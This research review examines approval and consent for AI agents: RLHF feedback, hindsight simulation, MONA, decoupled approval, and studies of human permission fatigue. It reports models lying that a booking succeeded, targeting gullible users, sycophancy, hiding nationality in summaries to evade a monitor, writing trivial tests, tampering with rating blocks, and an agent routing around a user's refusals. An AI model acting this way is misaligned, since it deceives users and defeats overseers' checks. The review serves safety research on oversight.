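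The problem seems to undermine later ratification most, because the AI has already changed the person's situation and written the report she is reading. An AI that seeks prior approval can also word its request cleverly and choose when to ask, but she can refuse before it acts. If she set an $800 limit before the AI could influence her, the limit reflects her own judgment.

Hypothetical consent can avoid this kind of influence if designers fix whose answer counts before the AI acts, as Trott and Byrnes do. But then nobody can check the answer, and an AI that favoured some action wouldn't need to manipulate anyone, because it could just imagine the person under conditions in which she agrees.

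Yudkowsky's caution about "yes" and "no" may also be useful here, because an AI that influences people's approval, on purpose or not, will mostly push them towards yes. If the traveller says after landing that she is happy with the ticket, that may show little about whether the assistant should have bought it. But if she objects despite all the assistant's efforts to please her, it has probably made a mistake.

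## Training experiments that reward AI for approval before or after the outcome

Developers already train AI systems on people's approval, usually in a simpler way than Christiano proposed for Arthur. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that its scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

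1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that 88 percent of raters will choose A. Developers then adjust the AI so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

The formula leaves out what raters know when they choose. They could judge the travel assistant's plan to buy the $900 seat before anyone knows how the trip will go. They could judge the message "Your flight is booked!" as soon as they read it, or wait and judge the purchase after the trip. In each case, their ratings only change what the assistant is likely to do next time, usually for somebody else, and don't give it permission for anything.

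Most raters judge an AI's work straight away. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, explains that such ratings are cheap to collect, while developers rarely measure outcomes that take longer to appear. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished work by imagining where it will probably lead. Because immediate ratings often depend on such forecasts, an AI can earn a better rating by making the outcome look better than it will be.

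### Ratings given straight away

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well real people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check it.

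After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, depending on the setup, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The evaluators had become worse at spotting wrong answers.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
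| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of chatbots in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model had learned, for example, to invent convincing statistics, and to write tangled programs that were wrong but passed the few tests the students thought to run. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy. Giving raters more time might not help much, because the ratings behind the first row came from people with no time limit. The fault could also lie in the reward model that imitated them, though. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

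Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, similar to the flight case, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Training counted a thumbs-up for a nonexistent booking like any other, although in law it wouldn't ratify anything because the user didn't know the booking had failed.

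In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Only 2 percent of the users were gullible enough to reward encouragement, but the model learned to identify them from background information about each user and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Suppose that sensible advice gets 1 point from an ordinary user and 0 from a gullible one, and encouragement gets the reverse. A model that always gives sensible advice averages 0.98. Treating the two groups differently raises the average only slightly, to 1, but the ratings include no penalty for doing so.

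Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the error and instead began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Published tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some behaved unrealistically, so the experiments show that training on such ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in practice.

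A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

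Immediate approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This could mean that short-term ratings are a poor guide to what people want, or that many people like to defer, in which case they might give the same answer if asked again a month later.

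### Ratings given after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the reward for raising false hopes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer in an online shop and can see a table of product features that the customer can't. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, whereas one trained with hindsight said that none did.

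Liang and colleagues measured each customer's "true utility" separately from her satisfaction. It is 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she needs, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 therefore scores 0.8. After training on immediate ratings, one small model had an almost perfect satisfaction rating but an average true utility of −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its satisfaction rating was lower but its average true utility was 0.18.

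Language models played the customers and raters in that training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
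| Rating after buyers learned the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it tested its update on users.

Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome depends on the television's real features, not on what the chatbot said about them. A customer's forecast comes partly from the chatbot's description, so a glowing description makes the forecast more favorable. The simulator doesn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model to simulate outcomes, average true utility after training was still positive, at 0.12.

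The simulation does have to run for long enough. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much each period counts relative to the one before, and let R be the gap between the best and worst results possible in one period. Liang and colleagues prove that looking N periods ahead misjudges the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 per month and R is 1, the largest possible difference between two options is 10. A judgment made with a year of hindsight could still be wrong by 2.5, and one made with three years by 0.2. A buyer finds out at once that a television lacks 8K, but judging a choice of degree or medical treatment might require simulating years of life, and errors in the simulator would matter more.

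People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot had talked someone out of a television that would have suited her, her second rating couldn't reflect this. Ratification outside the study has the same limitation, because people usually learn how their own choice turned out but rarely how the alternative would have.

### Ratings based on a forecast

Although outcomes are informative, an overseer may rate an action without looking at them because an AI can learn to produce outcomes that look good by means the overseer would reject. For example, a travel assistant might get its user a cheap ticket by falsely telling the airline that she is a student. If the trip is pleasant, she may rate the assistant highly without ever learning about the lie.

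*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases in which such a trick takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise the total of its present and future rewards, so the AI can learn to take a step because of what that step makes possible later. MONA, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the AI on each step using only the reward for that step. To keep the AI useful for longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward based on how useful they expect the step to be later. The AI still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

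In the MONA programming experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA adjusts the test-writing step using only the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 in both cases, so trivial tests have no advantage.

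The results matched this reasoning. The model with ordinary training wrote trivial tests, earned high rewards and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The setup was somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

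In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more harshly than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

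These experiments are better evidence for short-sighted training than for approval. Both methods used the same rewards, and no human overseer took part. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and ordinary training gave much the same result. A third experiment used a simple grid world where the AI had to push one box into a hole but could block a camera and score twice. The forecast mattered more in this experiment, and better forecasts made the short-sighted AI more reliable at the intended task.

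Even when MONA works, it can keep an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves by their expected results would have rated it poorly, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still catch and correct most bad behaviour by other means.

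Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world. In the original data, an AI with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while one trained with MONA and a perfect forecast never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect forecast with one that a program learned from examples. The best such AI never cheated either, but did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an AI that can do little has few chances to cheat. Heath trained these AIs for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have improved their work or brought back the cheating.

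### Why simulated outcomes helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Farquhar and colleagues also rated the loan summaries by their simulated outcomes. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the summary if the decision was correct. The model soon went back to hiding nationality in its tone, even though the training was still short-sighted. In RLHS, by contrast, simulated outcomes had made a chatbot more honest.

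The experiments had different results because the outcome in the shop was a better measure of what people cared about. A good outcome there was a suitable television at a low price, and the surest way to achieve it was to tell the customer the truth. In the loan task, a good outcome was a match with rigged data, and the surest way to get one was to use nationality. Rating in hindsight protects people from an AI that misleads them about results, but not from one that gets good results by unacceptable means. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that for very capable future systems it would be safer to rate by forecast and find other ways to deal with flattery.

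That conclusion depends on overseers who can forecast well. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers who can't do this could consult a prediction market or a team of researchers. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

### Ratings of actions the AI did not take

An AI could also interfere with its ratings. Suppose it can either do its job, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a hidden button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If people rate each action after it happens, doing the job gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so the AI learns to press the button.

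*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on Christiano's idea that an overseer can rate actions the AI didn't take. The AI independently chooses one action to carry out and one to ask about, and it learns only from the rating of the action it asked about. Suppose the overseer rates doing a job at 1 point and pressing a button at 0, but actually pressing the button adds 10 points to whatever rating the AI receives. If the AI presses the button half the time, the ratings of both actions rise by 5 points on average. The job then averages 6 points and the button 5, so the AI learns to do the job.

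Prior approval would also solve this problem, since a supervisor who scores each proposal before the AI acts can't be influenced by that action. Uesato and colleagues propose decoupling to get a similar benefit without making the AI wait. The supervisor then mostly rates actions the AI has not taken and may never take, so the ratings are neither permission nor ratification.

In one experiment, an AI collected apples in a simulated world and received its ratings through the positions of blocks that it could move. With ordinary training, it tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes. When it learned from approval of its own actions, one step at a time, the rate fell to 26 or 18 percent, depending on the learning method. With decoupled approval, the rate fell to 12 or 6 percent. An AI that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. Penalising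 tampering worked much worse, because the AI learned to move the blocks a little at a time and often avoided detection.

The proof behind the method assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. A button might do that, but persuasion usually changes some ratings more than others. If the travel assistant convinces its user that expensive seats are bargains, her ratings of expensive seats rise and her other ratings don't change. The AI then learns to buy expensive seats, even if it asks about different purchases from the ones it makes.

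### What a rater of simulated consequences agrees to

The training ratings in RLHS were a form of hypothetical consent, although they resemble ratification because they came after a simulated outcome. Nobody had bought anything. A language model played the customer and also produced the simulation, so each rating was a guess at what a customer would say if she knew how the purchase had turned out. A human rater in the same position would give a real opinion but would still have no purchase of her own to ratify. The people who tried the finished chatbots came closer to ratification because they chose a product themselves and then decided whether to keep it, although the researchers had told them what to shop for.

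Hypothetical consent depends on a stated condition under which the person would be asked, and the simulation supplies one. The 8K resolution was already missing when the customer chose, so showing this to a rater amounts to asking what the customer would have said if the chatbot had been honest. This is like telling the walker about the bridge. If a simulation instead shows that the traveller's interview was cancelled during the flight, the rating partly reflects luck. Training can average out that luck over many simulated trips, whereas a real traveller ratifies only once, after the trip she had. If 10 percent of simulated trips end in a cancellation and a rating of 1, and the rest earn a 5, buying the seat averages 4.6.

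Averaging does not help when the action changes what the person wants. RLHS avoids this problem by keeping the customer's preferences fixed in its formulas, but the problem would arise if a developer trained a surgical AI on ratings that simulated patients gave after waking up. Sun's patient, who refused cosmetic work and then loved his new nose, would give the operation the top rating, and the AI would learn to ignore refusals when it expected patients to approve afterward. An overseer who rated the plan beforehand, knowing that the patient had refused, would be much more likely to reject it. But she might also be easier to mislead with an overly favorable account of an operation that the patient had agreed to.

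Developers could try to get both benefits by showing overseers how earlier cases turned out, then having them rate new plans without seeing the results, but none of these experiments tested that. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's real judgements over time, since advice can look different once they have followed it. Such judgements would be much closer to ratification than simulated ones. They would probably share a weakness with the follow-up studies of psychiatric patients, because the users who felt most misled may have stopped replying.

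## Studies of people who approve AI agents' actions one by one

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and edits files on its user's computer. In its manual mode it asks permission first, which gives Anthropic a great deal of data on prior approval in everyday use. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval.

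Anthropic interprets the first two figures as signs of approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests should be approved. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99 percent. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97 percent, but on average catches fewer than one of the dangerous ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, we would need to know which requests each refused.

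The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no, but users may not be reading plans more carefully than commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. The rise from 93 to 97 percent may have occurred because users became less attentive or because Claude Code started making fewer bad requests.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate these explanations. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to shared software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers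 hadn't become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because a reviewer who trusts an agent more should still inspect its work as closely and leave as many comments. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality.

Users' settings are more telling. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request for approval. Five percent let every command run. Another 43 percent had rules such as one for all Python programs, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of these users may be supervising in another way, since Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s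 Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without review, and 31 involved requests that didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions. On O'Neill's view of consent, a user who clicks yes has agreed to run the file but not to whatever it does.

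### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a direct test of whether people notice a bad request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

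Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the result, because even early in a session about five testers in six let the command through. Testers also added little to the automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

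The setting is a more serious worry than chance, since there were more than a thousand testers. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and someone who thinks a test environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command that she would refuse on her own machine. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent is a difference between people and doesn't show how anyone changes as she tires. It also means that nobody could learn from a mistake, whereas a user who has lost a folder probably reads the next deletion request.

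The comparison with the automated check also needs some caution. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent should be considered together with how often the check blocks harmless commands, which Anthropic measured separately. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. These users had real code at stake, but they had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In an earlier article, Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with the automated check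 on high-stakes systems. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because few of the testers seem to have been reviewing carefully.

### What practitioners say they do

Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 about how they handle these requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought close reading defeated the purpose of having an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

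Most respondents described saving their attention for the requests that matter. Some 77 percent look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they didn't expect. This policy is sensible if people can spot a dangerous request while skimming, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. But 82 percent of respondents said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment, so the testers may have been following the same policy and checking less carefully because they were in one.

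Seventy percent of those surveyed said they pay close attention to permissions, but they were volunteers describing their own habits, and their answers are probably flattering. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt them. In that study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. Participants often missed the defect while feeling highly confident, and many had run only generic checks that could not have revealed it. They readily found the fault when the agent's code visibly failed a test. People seem to look closely once something has gone wrong, which is too late if the agent has already deleted something.

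Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because users may click approve when they are tired or facing a deadline. Implied authority in agency law also depends on what the user knew, and someone who approves forty requests without reading them leaves a record that wrongly suggests they knew what they were approving.

### Unread terms and cookie banners

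People were clicking through consent requests long before AI agents existed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) draws a comparison with terms of service, which internet users rarely read. Jenkins and colleagues use the example of cookie banners, which people learned to click through out of habit instead of giving informed consent, and they expect the same if agents ask about every decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies in which few phone users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and in which people accepted consent boxes that merely resembled familiar ones.

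Approving an agent's actions seems closer to clicking through cookie banners than to accepting terms of service. Terms of service are long and the reader can't change them, while cookie banners are short, appear constantly, interrupt what the person is doing, and rarely lead to harm she can see. An agent's requests are similar, although approving the wrong one can wipe a disk. But the agent's user set the task and can often tell when a request is unrelated to it, whereas a website visitor has little idea what the site will do with a cookie. Two thirds of the practitioners in the survey said they are less likely to agree to a request that doesn't match the task.

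### Rules that users write in advance

If frequent requests wear people down, one remedy is to let them write permission rules in advance. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar work and an airport trip. The assigned tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

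One group decided on every action. For another group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. The last group wrote rules first, telling the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
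|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest extra actions. The difference from the group that decided everything was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-review group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Most of the extra actions therefore became requests for approval, and participants approved two thirds of them. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group.

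It isn't clear why they said yes so readily. Participants who chose "never" had already blocked some actions, so the remaining requests included fewer that they were likely to refuse. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60 percent of all the extra actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40 percent among people who decided everything. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. Getting fewer requests didn't improve judgement in the model-review group either, but 18 decisions in a little over two minutes is hardly enough to tire people out.

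One can reasonably object to counting these approvals as failures. If the assistant asks whether to buy a lounge pass and the user says yes, the user has given prior approval, whatever the original task was. Some of the extra actions were also sensible. In the group that decided everything, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

Before the simulated day began, participants said what they would want in several example cases. In 56 instances, someone in the rules group was later asked to approve an action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of these they approved it. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, as they were entitled to, and nobody had real money or private messages at stake. But an assistant that followed their earlier answers would not have made these requests.

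### Harmless steps that add up

Even a careful reader can miss a violation that depends on more than one of the agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden because of the rows the agent copied earlier. The same problem could arise with a travel assistant that has an $800 limit for a whole trip. It might ask for approval of a $500 seat, then a $250 hotel room, then a $90 baggage fee. Each is under the limit, but the total is $840.

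Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
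| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of how the facts were arranged. In the invoice case, the combined statement told the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor, but didn't call this a violation. Reviewers who saw such statements approved fewer forbidden requests. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but this was uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Approvals didn't fall for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where one would most hope for an improvement.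 Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface.

The evidence for showing reviewers more information is stronger, since they approved 55.0 percent of forbidden requests with the plainest interface and 32.5 percent with the full log. But reviewers with more information also took longer and refused more legitimate requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests were forbidden and these rates stayed the same, moving from the short description to the combined statement would stop about three more forbidden requests. It would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add more than four hours of reading.

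The rates would probably be different in ordinary use, where a reviewer might go for days without seeing a request that should be refused. In this study, half the requests deserved a refusal, and reviewers with the plainest interface caught 45 percent of violations, about three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks and the people were different, but it must have helped reviewers to know that refusing was normal.

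A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that helped people check an agent's work against a list of requirements. It made users more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because of the green ticks beside requirements that they or the system had confirmed by mistake.

### Choosing what to ask about

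None of these studies tested whether people catch the same fault more often in a command, a plan or a rule, so they don't directly show which is best to submit for approval. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, which found that the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected users' ability to correct them. This is a reason not to expect too much from approval of any one of the three.

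Plans have some clear advantages, though. There are few of them, they come before the agent has done anything, and they describe its intentions in terms a user can compare with her own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers often draft plans together with their agents because agents on their own tend to fill gaps in their instructions badly. But a plan can leave out details that matter, and the agent may not follow the plan once it starts work. A user who approves "remove old files", for example, hasn't seen which files the agent will remove.

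In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on tasks with many steps, confirming the result either only at the end or also at intermediate points that a model had chosen to save time. Four in five preferred the intermediate checks, which reduced the time tasks took by 13.5 percent. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 30, a check at step 10 catches the error after seven more steps, while a check at the end catches it after 27. The time saved depends on how often agents make mistakes, so it should shrink as they improve. It also depends on the user being able to fix a mistake by redoing the work, which isn't possible if the agent has already sent an email.

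Standing rules depend on users' willingness to commit to an answer. In Yan's experiment, the required tasks never involved reading private information, so "never" would have blocked every extra action in that category without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't need private information, and "never" rules in other categories did block 11 required actions. Users might find it easier to commit to a narrower rule, such as "never pay more than $800 for a flight" instead of "never spend money", because it leaves less to regret.

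A refusal also needs a scope. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. After a while it stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with his refusals. A single "deny" button can't show whether someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file is happy for it to finish the job without the password, or wants it to stay away from anything that needs the password.

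*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as already showing strain. Such approval still seems worth keeping for actions that are rare and hard to undo, where a mistaken yes does the most damage and requests are too infrequent for saying yes to become a habit. These requests also justify half a minute of reading, so they are the natural place to show the combined effect of earlier steps. A travel assistant built this way would ask once, before the nonrefundable purchase, instead of before each search and comparison, and would show the trip's total next to the user's $800 limit.

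## Developers' rules, permission classifiers and incidents in deployed agents

A travel assistant that asks once, before the nonrefundable purchase, still needs rules for everything it does without asking. Developers write some of these rules down and train their models to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document partly a target and explains why the models fall short of it, for example because training can accidentally teach them something else. The Model Spec is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thinks a model should do than of what its models do.

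### What OpenAI's models may do without asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) requires a "scope of autonomy" that the model and the user both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. A product's design can set the scope, or the model can propose one. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant lists its plans, including a total budget of $4,000, a preference for non-stop flights and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead.

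The user hadn't mentioned a budget or non-stop flights, so the assistant relied on hypothetical consent by guessing what the user would accept. The user's yes to the list turns that guess into prior approval only if the user has read the list.

The model must keep to the agreed scope until the user or developer explicitly widens it. "No exceptions apply", even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. An assistant with an $800 limit may not buy the $900 seat, however sure it is that the user would want it. It has to report the problem and wait, and if the user is in the air, the seat will probably sell. The user's approval on landing wouldn't make the purchase compliant, because approval has to come first. Users will sometimes lose seats they wanted under this rule, but they get a limit they can rely on, which Enoch's idea of sovereignty requires.

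When the model is acting within the scope, OpenAI tells it to assume that users have preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. For example, if two flights both cost $700, it can choose the one that lands at 6 p.m. over the one that lands at 3 a.m. This is hypothetical consent based on a reasonable person instead of the actual user, as in the first half of the Ontario court's emergency rule. Anything the user has said or implied takes priority over the assumption.

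It can be hard to tell an unstated detail from a limit, as with the two readings of "$800". OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fixed fields, including one for the maximum cost. That field would remove the ambiguity as long as the user agreed that $800 was a maximum. The scope must also expire after a set time, and it binds any other AI the model delegates work to.

### The October 2026 revision

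OpenAI replaced this version several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the aim as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

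The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec limits what a model may do with its guesses about what a user would decide. Without this limit, the update could have given hypothetical consent a much larger role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Demski made the same distinction for his golem, whose helper could discuss the golem's wishes but not act on the wishes the golem would have after long reflection.

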